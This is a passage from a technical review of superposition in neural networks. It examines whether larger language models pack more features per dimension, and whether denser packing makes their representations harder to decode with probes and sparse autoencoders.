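The rule assumes that the errors are independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds this reasonable for sparse, weakly correlated features, although interference between correlated features can reinforce the correct reading. If all 50 errors had the same sign, they would add up to *k*/√*m*, which is 0.5 in the wider layer and 1.6 in the narrower one, where the error would be larger than the signal.

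The same gap between typical and worst cases appears in theorems that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved about the toy model's readout. They treated each feature as either on or off and asked when ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf* + *b*) is positive for exactly the active features. With well-spread directions and a suitable bias, this works on nearly all random inputs as long as the average number of active features is at most of order *m*/log *d*. It is guaranteed to work for every possible combination only up to about √*m* active features. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these expressions come to about 720 and 100, but the theorems leave constant factors unspecified.

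This complicates premise 3, that denser codes are harder to decode. If 50 features are active in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, going from 10,000 stored features to a million multiplies the packing ratio (stored features per dimension) by 100, but the typical error in reading any one feature rises only from 0.21 to 0.22.

Density also matters because each absent feature can cause a false alarm. Suppose a reader counts a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5, and the errors follow a bell curve. In the layer with 1,000 dimensions, about 90 of the 10,000 features would be false alarms, compared with 50 that are really active. With a million features, there would be more than 12,000 false alarms. If the layer had 10,000 dimensions, the cut-off would be seven standard deviations from zero, and even a million features would produce practically no false alarms. Methods that search for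 the few features that best explain the whole representation can do better than a cut-off. Premise 3 is therefore true for a fixed width and a simple readout, but a wider layer can hold many more features per dimension and still be easier to read.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers often first suspect superposition when they find a polysemantic neuron, which is one that responds to several unrelated things. However, polysemantic neurons can also appear in layers without superposition.

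In the "fromage" layer, for example, the first entry had two meanings, but the directions for French and food were perpendicular, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The features were only rotated relative to the entries, so rotating them back would have given each feature its own entry. Rotation can't undo superposition, because some of the directions aren't perpendicular and rotation leaves the angles between them unchanged.

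In some layers, nothing in training favors lining features up with single entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers it first assigns to words) and apply the opposite rotation to the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but every entry would have a different meaning. Single entries matter more in layers that apply a ReLU to each entry, because the ReLU treats the directions of those entries differently from all other directions.

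Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training could leave those features on that neuron even though other neurons were free.

Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a stated error. Their packing ratio is the number of recoverable features per dimension, so the same layer can have different ratios with different decoders. For the French and Latin features in one dimension, the ratio is 2 with a ReLU readout if the features are rare, but 0 with a linear readout and an error limit below one half.

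For premise 2, this means a count of polysemantic neurons is a poor measure of how crowded a layer is. A large model could have thousands of them and still have a packing ratio of 1.

### When packing pays

Storing features in overlapping directions helps when the features are sparse and similarly important, and the layer has fewer dimensions than features. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the network can give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others and reproduce every feature without error, so overlap has no benefit.

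In one simplified model that Shi and colleagues describe, features must be sparse enough to share dimensions, and the threshold is fairly exact. It depends on the ratio of a feature's average fourth power to the square of its average squared value, after shifting the feature so that its mean is zero. If this ratio is above 3, moderately important features can share dimensions in the best solution. Below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For example, a feature that is usually 0 but takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, with a total probability of *p*, has a ratio of 1/*p*, so sharing can be optimal if the feature is active less than a third of the time. Other models may have a different threshold.

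Importance matters because a network with too little room can drop the features that contribute least. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature and the sparsity of both. Depending on these settings, the network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first or gave it the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved a version without a bias exactly. He found that the two features can also end up with the same direction when both are important and often active, so that the layer stores only a blend of them.

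A rare feature also matters less because errors on it add less to the average loss. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. The other four directions moved towards it. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. A layer tends to store more features when all of them are sparse, but it may not store a feature that is much rarer than the others.

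The evidence for most of this came from experiments on small networks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proved part of it for a variant of the toy model. The variant has no bias, treats all features as equally important and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Like the ReLU, the cube suppresses interference, since it shrinks a false reading of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a true reading of 1 unchanged.

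If the directions are perpendicular, such a network can reduce its error, compared with storing nothing, by at most an amount proportional to *pm*, where *p* is the probability that a feature is active and *m* is the number of dimensions. A linear network can do no better with any arrangement of directions. With the cube and overlapping directions, the reduction is proportional to *pm*³, provided that there are more than *m*³ features and *p* is below about 1/*m*³. For a layer with 10 dimensions, this is the difference between storing 10 features and storing 1,000, up to constant factors. The condition on *p* is strict, because on average no more than about one of the 1,000 stored features can be active at a time. For less sparse data, the proven upper and lower limits on the reduction are further apart, and nobody yet knows how much overlapping directions can help.

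Guo and colleagues studied the effect of widening the layer in the original toy model, using 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active on each input. Although the features were interchangeable, a narrow layer learned to store some at nearly full strength and drop the others almost completely. Storing another feature interferes with all the rest, and in a narrow layer that interference adds more error than leaving the feature out.

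The network stored more features as its width grew, until at a critical width it stored all of them. Guo and colleagues' theory puts this width at around *k* log(*d*/*k*), multiplied by an unspecified constant. Without that constant, the formula gives about 265 dimensions for their data. Their derivation treats interference as random noise and is not a full proof, but its predictions matched the networks they trained. When some features were more common than others, the network stored the common ones first and the critical width was larger.

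The network stored more features than it had dimensions at every reported width. The ratio of stored features to dimensions was highest near the critical width. Beyond that width there were no features left to add, so each extra dimension lowered the ratio, while the error kept falling roughly in proportion to 1/*m*.

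## Whether packing gets denser as models grow

Unlike the toy model, a language model may keep storing new features as it gets wider. Premise 2 requires the number of features, *d*, to grow faster than the width, *m*. For openly published models, *m* is public, but nobody knows *d*, so researchers have had to study the question indirectly.

### Superposition under experimental control

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies superposition to explain why a language model's loss falls regularly as the model grows. In its version of the toy model, some features are more common than others. In most of the experiments, the probability of the *i*th most common feature was proportional to 1/*i*^α. With α = 1, the tenth most common feature appears a tenth as often as the most common one, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in ordinary text. The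 networks had to reconstruct 1,000 or 10,240 features from layers of 8 to 1,024 dimensions, and inputs usually averaged one active feature each.

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how much a network packs, while keeping its width and data the same. The data normally determine packing, so comparing datasets would have changed both at once. Weight decay is a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A feature's direction survives the shrinkage only if it reduces the loss enough, and the directions of rare features tend to vanish. With weight decay on, the network stored roughly *m* features and dropped the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, they pulled each feature's vector towards length 1 instead of shrinking it, so every feature kept a direction.

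Under weak superposition, the loss comes almost entirely from features the network doesn't represent. It is the average number of these features active in an input, multiplied by 4/3, the average squared value of an active feature. Widening the layer lets the network represent the next most common features, so how much the loss falls depends on how common they are. If α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

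Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Squared overlaps are about 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, so the loss should halve each time the width doubles. It nearly did in the networks with 10,240 features. When Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/*m*^*a*, they found *a* = 1.01 ± 0.05 for feature frequencies that fall exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 for those that follow a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for those that fall linearly. The loss fell faster than 1/*m* only when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5.

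At any given width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower losses. This supports the intuition behind premise 2, that a network with limited width predicts better if it packs in more features. But the result doesn't show what happens as networks grow, which is what the premise is about.

### How many features get good directions

Under strong superposition, every feature had a direction, but the directions' lengths fell into two groups, one above 1 and one below. The longer directions belonged to the more common features, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. Their average squared overlap was close to the minimum set by the Welch bound. The rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, some of which hardly shrank as the layer widened.

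The trained networks strongly represented around *m*²/2 features, or all of them once *m*²/2 exceeded the total. This is probably because the best possible arrangement, called an equiangular tight frame, can contain at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 directions, which is close to *m*²/2 for a wide layer. In such a frame, every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, which equals the Welch bound. The maximum number of directions is three in a plane and six in three dimensions, where they lie along the lines joining opposite corners of an icosahedron. The networks did not form perfect frames, but in most cases their overlaps were more uniform than those of random directions.

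The table below applies the *m*²/2 rule to an imaginary language with 50,000 features. The rule comes from a toy model, so the table does not describe any real network.

| Width, *m* | All features per dimension, *d*/*m* | Strongly represented features | Strongly represented features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 316 | 158 | about 50,000 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
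| 4,000 | 12.5 | 50,000 | 12.5 |

The layer gets less crowded with every increase in width if we count all features, but if we count only the strongly represented ones, packing rises up to a width of √(2*d*), here 316, and then falls. A researcher who counted only strongly represented features in narrow layers could wrongly expect packing to keep rising with size.

Guo and colleagues trained networks that could drop features. In those networks, the peak instead came near the critical width, which depends mainly on how many features are active at once. So the peak's location is uncertain even in toy models. By Liu and colleagues' rule, a layer with 4,000 dimensions is past the peak only if it has fewer than 8 million features to store. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from a single large model, so today's models may not be past the peak.

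Past the peak, the outcome depends on how fast *d* grows. If *d* grew as *m*^1.5, for example, doubling the width would multiply the number of features by 2.8 and the packing ratio (all features per dimension) by 1.4. Premise 2 would then be true, but the average squared overlap between directions would still fall by about half.

### Four families of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, four families of openly available language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the model's last grid of weights. The head has one row per token and turns the final representation into a score for each possible next token. Every row had a length well above zero and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so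 they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, though the points were too scattered for Liu and colleagues to fit a curve. They did fit a curve to the models' losses on four collections of text:

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *L*₀.

*L*₀ is the part of the loss that width does not affect, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fit used a separate *L*₀ for each combination of model family and text collection, but the same *C* and *a* for all of them. The best fit was *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

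These results fit the theory well, but they provide little evidence about premise 2, because tokens are a poor substitute for features here. Developers set the vocabulary and width before training. All four sizes of GPT-2 have the same 50,257 tokens, while their widths run from 768 to 1,600, so the number of tokens per dimension falls from 65 to 31. Premise 2 is about the features a model learns during training, such as "this is legal Latin" or "this remark is sarcastic". A larger model might learn many more of these features with the same vocabulary.

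The overlaps can't show how many features there are either. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is 0.00098 for 50,000 directions and 0.00100 for 5 million. Random directions would also average 0.00100, or 1/*m* in a layer with *m* dimensions. If overlap falls as models get wider, that is good evidence that directions in wider models interfere less with one another, but almost any number of directions would produce the same fall.

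The exponent also doesn't isolate the effect of how models represent tokens. Wider models are usually deeper as well, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from how the layers process a text. They expect that part of the loss to shrink at a similar rate in models with well-balanced width and depth, but they could not measure it.

One of their observations favours premise 2. Developers seem to have scaled models from about 70 billion to 700 billion weights mainly by adding depth. If width stops growing while models keep learning more features, those features could crowd the existing dimensions, as the premise predicts. But a deeper model also has more layers to spread them over, and each layer can discard what later layers no longer need.

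### Reasons to pack more at the same size

Engineers could also make packing denser on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that stronger superposition lowered the loss of their toy networks, and they propose encouraging it so that smaller language models can match larger ones. They suggest that increased superposition may explain the faster training of nGPT, an architecture that keeps its representations and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, but they have not tested this.

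Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, also found that packing can speed up learning. In their toy experiment, a "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" with 1,024 input features. A student with one dimension per feature learned the features in order of frequency, and its loss fell slowly, in proportion to only *t*^−0.09 for one set of data, where *t* is training time. Other students had to pack the same features into fewer dimensions. In the middle of training, their loss fell roughly as 1/*t* whatever the feature frequencies were, because they learned common and rare features in parallel. Their narrower layers limited their final loss.

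The crowded students also had a ReLU and a bias, which the uncrowded student lacked, and Chen and colleagues report that the 1/*t* rate appears only when both are present. They imposed the packing with a fixed random projection, so the experiment shows how packing affects training, not whether training would produce it. They also found that the best width for each computing budget grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.27. Because the number of features was fixed, the best student for a larger budget was less crowded.

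### Estimating the number of features

Testing premise 2 properly requires an estimate of *d* for features that nobody has listed in advance. Bereska and colleagues come closest with ψ, the ratio of effective features to neurons, which they calculate from a sparse autoencoder.

They tested the measure on 100 toy networks that each squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They first calculated reference values from the networks' own weights, which show the overlaps directly. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations, as researchers would have to do with a real network, and calculated ψ from that. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. A simpler measure based on the sizes of the weights did badly on the autoencoder, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the reference values ran from about 1 to 4.

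A high correlation means that ψ ranks networks correctly, but the absolute value of ψ depends on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They tested increasingly large autoencoder dictionaries on a network with 64 neurons. The count of effective features levelled off when the penalty on activity was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept growing because the autoencoder divided single features into ever finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings. This is a serious problem for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model may need a larger dictionary.

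The measure has nevertheless shown that training can change packing while the width stays the same. The sharp drop at grokking is one example, and the effect of dropout is another. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues expected dropout might increase ψ, because a feature has to spread over several neurons to survive. Instead, it reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They attribute this to backup copies of features taking up room that other features could have used. The effect was strongest in narrow networks, and accuracy fell too.

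Adversarial training, in which the training examples include inputs altered slightly to fool the network, had less uniform effects. Bereska and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and compared each one with a normally trained classifier of the same width. Networks trained to distinguish two classes gained effective features, in some cases twice as many. Networks with ten classes tended to lose them, by as much as 60%. The effect also depended on width, as single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features while those with 512 gained them, even on ten classes. Some late layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, ended up with four times as many.

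The results for wide networks show how premise 2 could be true, since a network with spare capacity used it to store more features. But each comparison was between two networks of the same width, so the study does not show whether a wide classifier has more effective features per neuron than a narrow one.

The largest language model that Bereska and colleagues measured was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest models in Liu and colleagues' sample. Its most crowded part was an early block of neurons. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features there, which gives a ψ of about 11, while a figure caption reports 10,000, which gives about 20. Both values are well above 1. Packing also varied a great deal within the model, as the number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and then fell before the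 output. Anyone claiming that packing gets denser with size would therefore have to specify which layers they are comparing.

### Measurements across model sizes

The oldest relevant evidence comes from 2023, when Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. They looked for more than 100 known features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. If one neuron is enough to predict that a text is in French, the model has concentrated that feature in that neuron. On average, the probes needed fewer neurons per feature in larger models. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into more specific features, and others showed no clear trend.

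Those results are evidence against the idea that known features become steadily more tangled as models grow. But they don't measure *d*/*m*. Probes only test for properties the experimenters chose, so they can't show how many other features a larger model has added, and the splitting suggests that it does add some.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the token embeddings of dozens of open language models. It measured the overlap between every pair of embeddings in a model and used the average plus two standard deviations as ε, the amount of accidental overlap the model tolerates. The models fell into two groups. In one, ε was above 0.2 and the embeddings were not close to perpendicular, often because the model used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. In the other, ε was below 0.1, and wider models tended to have smaller values. Few of the models had more than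 6,000 dimensions, so the trend is uncertain at the largest widths.

Guha then estimated how many directions could fit in a layer at each level of tolerance. He arranged up to 32,000 vectors by computer to keep their largest overlap as small as possible, and found that the results closely followed

*d* ≤ *m* exp(*m*ε²/1.293).

For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and an ε of 0.0645, Guha reports room for about 40 million directions, using a version of the formula with more adjustable constants. The simpler version above gives about 2 billion, although both versions fit the simulated data very well. He warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and that they are estimates of how many directions could exist, not how many a model has learned to use.

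The formula still gives a rough idea of what the trend in ε would mean. If ε shrank as 1/√*m*, like the overlaps between random directions, *m*ε² would stay constant and the number of directions that fit would grow only in proportion to *m*, so capacity per dimension would be the same in large and small models. For capacity per dimension to rise, ε has to fall more slowly than 1/√*m*. Guha does not report the rate or settle why embeddings are further apart in wider models. Wider models may need more reliable readings, there may be a limit to how many concepts are useful, or the trend may reflect some other difference between large and small models.

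No published study appears to have counted learned features per dimension across several sizes of language model with a single method. Bereska and colleagues list billion-parameter models as future work. Researchers could apply their measure to every Pythia model, using the same texts and the same autoencoder training rules, though they might still disagree about the choice of dictionary size.

Guo and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the number of features without autoencoders. In their theory, the critical width and the loss depend on how many features the data contain and how often they occur, so researchers might be able to infer the number of features from measured losses. They cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow "student" models to imitate a larger language model. Below a certain width, the students' loss stopped falling at a floor, as expected if they had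 to leave features out. Extending this method would require knowing how many features are active at once in real text, which is also uncertain.

### Storing features and computing with them

Storage alone puts almost no limit on how many features a layer can pack. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer can represent an exponential number of features, and later layers can access them, as long as few are active at a time. Guo and colleagues' formula for the critical width implies the same. If we ignore its unspecified constant, a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 50 features active at a time could store about 24 billion features.

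But a network also has to compute with what it stores. For example, it might combine "this word is French" and "this word names a food" into "this is probably a menu". Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about families of simple yes-or-no tasks with sparse inputs. A fixed-depth network that can compute any task in such a family needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers.

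A counting argument shows why. Suppose a layer must turn each of 50,000 features into a different one of 50,000 others, as a bilingual dictionary pairs each French word with an English one. There are 50,000! possible pairings, so the network's weights must hold log₂(50,000!), or about 708,000 bits, to specify one of them. Even if each weight could hold 16 useful bits, which is generous, the network would need at least 44,000 weights, about as many as connect two layers of 210 dimensions each. Merely storing the features, with 10 active at a time, takes about 85 dimensions by Guo and colleagues' formula without its constant.

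| Number of features | Width to store them, 10 active | Least width to compute an arbitrary pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 85 | 210 |
| 5,000,000 | 131 | 2,550 |

To handle a hundred times as many features, a network needs to be about 1.5 times as wide for storage but 12 times as wide for computation. This is because each extra dimension multiplies the number of directions that fit, while the number of weights between two layers grows only as the square of the width.

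The count gives a minimum, and a real network might need much more, because interference can corrupt a computation as well as a reading. Theorists have shown that this problem is manageable in some cases. In 2024, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that checks every pair of *d* sparse features and detects whether both are present. It needs only about *d*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if its inputs are already in superposition. Adler and Shavit's constructions for logical operations of this kind also come close to their own lower limit.

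It is less clear that training finds such solutions. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a small network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, an apparent case of "compressed computation". The network had a lower loss than one that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. Jai Bhagat, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues then traced this advantage to the training targets, which accidentally mixed the inputs together. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. They concluded that the network was probably not computing in superposition.

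If trained networks compute less efficiently than the best designs, they may be unable to use many of the features they have room to store. Training would then be unlikely to pack those features in, since storing a feature that no later layer uses doesn't improve predictions. But even the theoretical minimum would allow denser packing in wider layers. For the pairing task, it permits at most about 12 million features in a layer with 4,000 dimensions (2,900 per dimension) and 43 million in one with 8,000 (5,400 per dimension). Whether a model uses that capacity depends on how many more features are useful for it to learn as it grows.

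## When a packed code can still be decoded

Even if larger models pack more features into each dimension, this makes them harder to read only if denser codes are harder to decode (premise 3). How hard a code is to decode also depends on how many features are active at once, which decoder reads the layer, and whether the decoder must be right on every input or only on most.

### How wide a layer has to be

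Suppose a layer stores *d* = 1,000,000 features, of which *k* = 50 are active on each input. A strict test of a linear readout requires it to read every feature to within a fixed error for every combination of 50 active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width of order *k*² log *d* is enough to pass this test. The bound contains *k*² because the test includes the worst combinations, in which all the overlaps between features shift a reading in the same direction. To keep 50 such errors below 1/2 in total, each overlap has to stay below 0.01, and making overlaps *k* times smaller takes about *k*² times as many dimensions.

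No arrangement of directions can do much better. The same paper proves that passing the test takes a width of at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*), even if the directions used for readout differ from those that store the features. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't lower this limit, because whenever a ReLU can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a cut-off on the linear readout can too.

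Sparse recovery is a more powerful way to decode. Because the layer has fewer dimensions than features, infinitely many lists of feature values would produce the same representation. Basis pursuit, a standard method, picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to have few active features. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of *k* active features when the layer's width is of order *k* log(*d*/*k*).

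As in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorems, a linear readout needs much less width if it only has to handle typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that a width of order *k* log *d* is enough for the readout to be accurate with high probability when the combination of active features is fixed and the directions are random.

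| Active features, *k* | Stored features, *d* | Linear readout, every combination: *k*² log *d* | Linear readout, a typical combination: *k* log *d* | Sparse recovery: *k* log(*d*/*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 million | 34,500 | 690 | 500 |
| 50 | 1 billion | 51,800 | 1,040 | 840 |
| 100 | 1 million | 138,000 | 1,380 | 920 |

These figures use natural logarithms and leave out constant factors, which can be large, so they show how the requirements grow but not how wide a real layer must be. For errors below 1/2 with 50 of a million features active, the construction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* takes about 550,000 dimensions to cover every combination. Vompa's bound gives about 7,600 for a typical combination and a 1% chance of failure. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

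Storing a thousand times as many features multiplies the required width by only 1.5 to 1.7. Doubling the number of features active at once nearly doubles the required width for sparse recovery and quadruples it for a linear readout that must handle every combination. So if larger models become harder to decode at a given width, it is more likely because more features are active at once than because more are stored.

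The right test depends on why someone is reading the model. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have overlapping directions that help the readout, but this overlap doesn't help with a text about Christmas in July. A readout that works on typical combinations may be enough for studying everyday behaviour, but someone looking for rare failures, or facing an opponent who chooses the inputs, needs something closer to the strict guarantee.

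### A misleading score

The way researchers score a readout can also make a readable layer look unreadable. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout of *d* features from *m* dimensions can recover at most *m*/*d* of their variation on average, however sparse they are. This gives the earlier limit of 1/2 for two features in one dimension, and a limit of 1% for a million features in 10,000 dimensions.

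Yet in this same layer, a cut-off at 0.5 picked out 50 active features with almost no false alarms. Each feature is active on only one input in 20,000, so its variance is about 0.00005. Interference adds an average squared error of about 0.005, a hundred times as much, almost all of it on inputs where the feature is absent. These errors are small compared with a true reading of 1, so the cut-off removes them. A researcher who scored linear probes by *R*² would conclude that the layer had lost 99% of the information, even though checking only whether each feature is present recovers nearly all of it.

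### When no decoder can help

No decoder, including sparse recovery, can distinguish two combinations of features that map to the same point. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3, each with a value of 1, produce the same point as feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62. Basis pursuit would return feature 2, because it minimizes the total absolute value of the features, and 0.62 is less than 1 + 1.

The guarantee for sparse recovery therefore requires directions that prevent such collisions. The difference between two lists with *k* active features has at most 2*k* nonzero values. Under a condition called restricted isometry, every such difference keeps roughly its original length when the layer compresses it into *m* dimensions, so two different lists can't land on the same point. Random directions very probably satisfy this condition if the layer is wide enough. Shi and colleagues caution that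 a trained network's directions may not, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

No decoder can reliably recover every combination below a width of order *k* log(*d*/*k*), so density has a limit. Elhage and colleagues point out that this limit also restricts how much their toy network can pack, because its single linear map and ReLU are much weaker than a sparse-recovery algorithm. If a network's own later layers read a feature accurately, an outside decoder at least as powerful could too, provided it knew what to look for.

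The decoders researchers usually use may be weaker than the network's own decoding, though. Vompa argues that a standard sparse autoencoder is essentially a linear readout with a cut-off, while several transformer layers could in theory decode by repeated correction, estimating the active features, subtracting their contribution and decoding what remains. A language model could then store features too densely for a standard autoencoder to read. This argument is about what transformers can compute, and trained models may not decode this way.

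Some newer autoencoders use repeated correction. One from 2025 finds the best-matching direction, subtracts it and searches again. Vompa's version revises its whole estimate at each step and keeps only the largest values. Vompa found that subtracting one direction at a time had a larger advantage in language models, whose active features vary greatly in strength, than in vision models, where the strengths are more even.

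### When the directions are unknown

These guarantees all assume that the feature directions are known, but a researcher studying a language model starts with only its activations and weights. The directions are identifiable if only one dictionary fits both the data and some stated assumptions, apart from differences in the order, sign and scale of its entries.

A dictionary can reproduce every activation and still have the wrong entries. Suppose a network stores "this text is about a scientist" and "this text is about Einstein" along two perpendicular directions, and each feature has a value of 1 when active. The true dictionary has these two directions as its entries. Every text about Einstein is also about a scientist, so this dictionary represents a text about Einstein with both entries active. Another dictionary keeps the scientist entry but replaces the Einstein entry with a direction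 halfway between the two. It can represent the same text with the halfway entry alone, at a value of √2.

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly. But many sparse autoencoders add a penalty proportional to the sum of the active values. That sum is 2 for the true dictionary and 1.41 for the rival, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the rival. The rival's "scientist" entry responds to every scientist except Einstein, an error called feature absorption.

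Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe how a general scientist entry can split into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. This is called feature splitting. It isn't a mistake if the network does distinguish these people, because the researcher then learns something true about the network. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a good tool should stop at the finest distinctions the network has learned.

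In the Einstein example, each feature had its own dimension, so absorption doesn't require superposition and a less crowded layer wouldn't prevent it. The scientist feature also remained easy to decode, because a linear probe trained on labelled texts could find its original direction and read it correctly for Einstein too.

Theorists have proved that autoencoders can find the true directions, but only under particular assumptions. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues showed in 2025 that the best solutions for the autoencoders they analysed match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Other researchers have proved that a modified autoencoder recovers the features when the activations come from a specified statistical model. A language model's activations may not meet these conditions, even if the recovered entries have recognisable names.

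"The direction of a feature" can mean the direction that stores it or the direction that reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a construction in which the two are almost completely different. It starts with nearly perpendicular directions, then adds one shared component to all the storage directions and another to all the reading directions. The second shared component is nearly perpendicular to everything else. If the shared components are three times as long as the individual ones, any two storage directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Each readout still responds to its own feature and barely responds to the others.

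A linear map could read this layer accurately, even though the overlaps between storage directions alone would suggest severe interference. The construction depends on long vectors and fails if every vector must have a length near 1. It helps explain why a sparse autoencoder can use one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back.

### Sparse autoencoders on large models

By 2024, researchers had shown that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable features in commercial language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for abstract concepts such as sarcasm and errors in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the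 autoencoders only on text.

| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Entries still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

An entry counted as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many in use. Some of the dead entries could represent very rare concepts, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number, which suggests that many were wasted. Gao and colleagues extended the method to GPT-4 the same year, using a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input.

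The size of a model's dictionary doesn't show how many entries the model needs, because researchers often choose that size in advance. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a common setting of 32 entries per dimension. This gave 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion weights) and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B (about 8 billion). The ratio would have been 32 even if the larger model packed its features more tightly.

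Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. A larger model that knows about more obscure people and places will therefore need a larger dictionary, even if it is wide enough to store these features without packing them more tightly.

Finding rare concepts takes a lot of computation because the autoencoder needs both more entries and more text. The computation required is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, the best values of both grew with the available computation, and the number of entries grew somewhat faster. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. If training time grew only with the number of entries, an autoencoder with 34 million entries for the same Gemma layer would take more than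 200 days to train on that processor.

All three Claude dictionaries used fewer than 300 entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, is sometimes called dark matter. It might contain features missing from the dictionary, structure that no short list of directions can describe, or errors made by the autoencoder. The percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

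### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a packing ratio of 32 counting all features, with an average of 20 features active at a time. This was a demanding test because *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 100, roughly equal to the number of dimensions. They gave each of four types of autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct average number of active features.

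When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. It differs from TopK mainly in that it enforces sparsity on average over a batch of inputs rather than on each input.

The failing autoencoders had the same data, packing ratio and sparsity as TopK, so density alone can't explain their failure. They also left about a third of the variance unexplained even though every activation was an exact sum of a few known directions, so a large unexplained remainder doesn't have to contain an unknown kind of structure.

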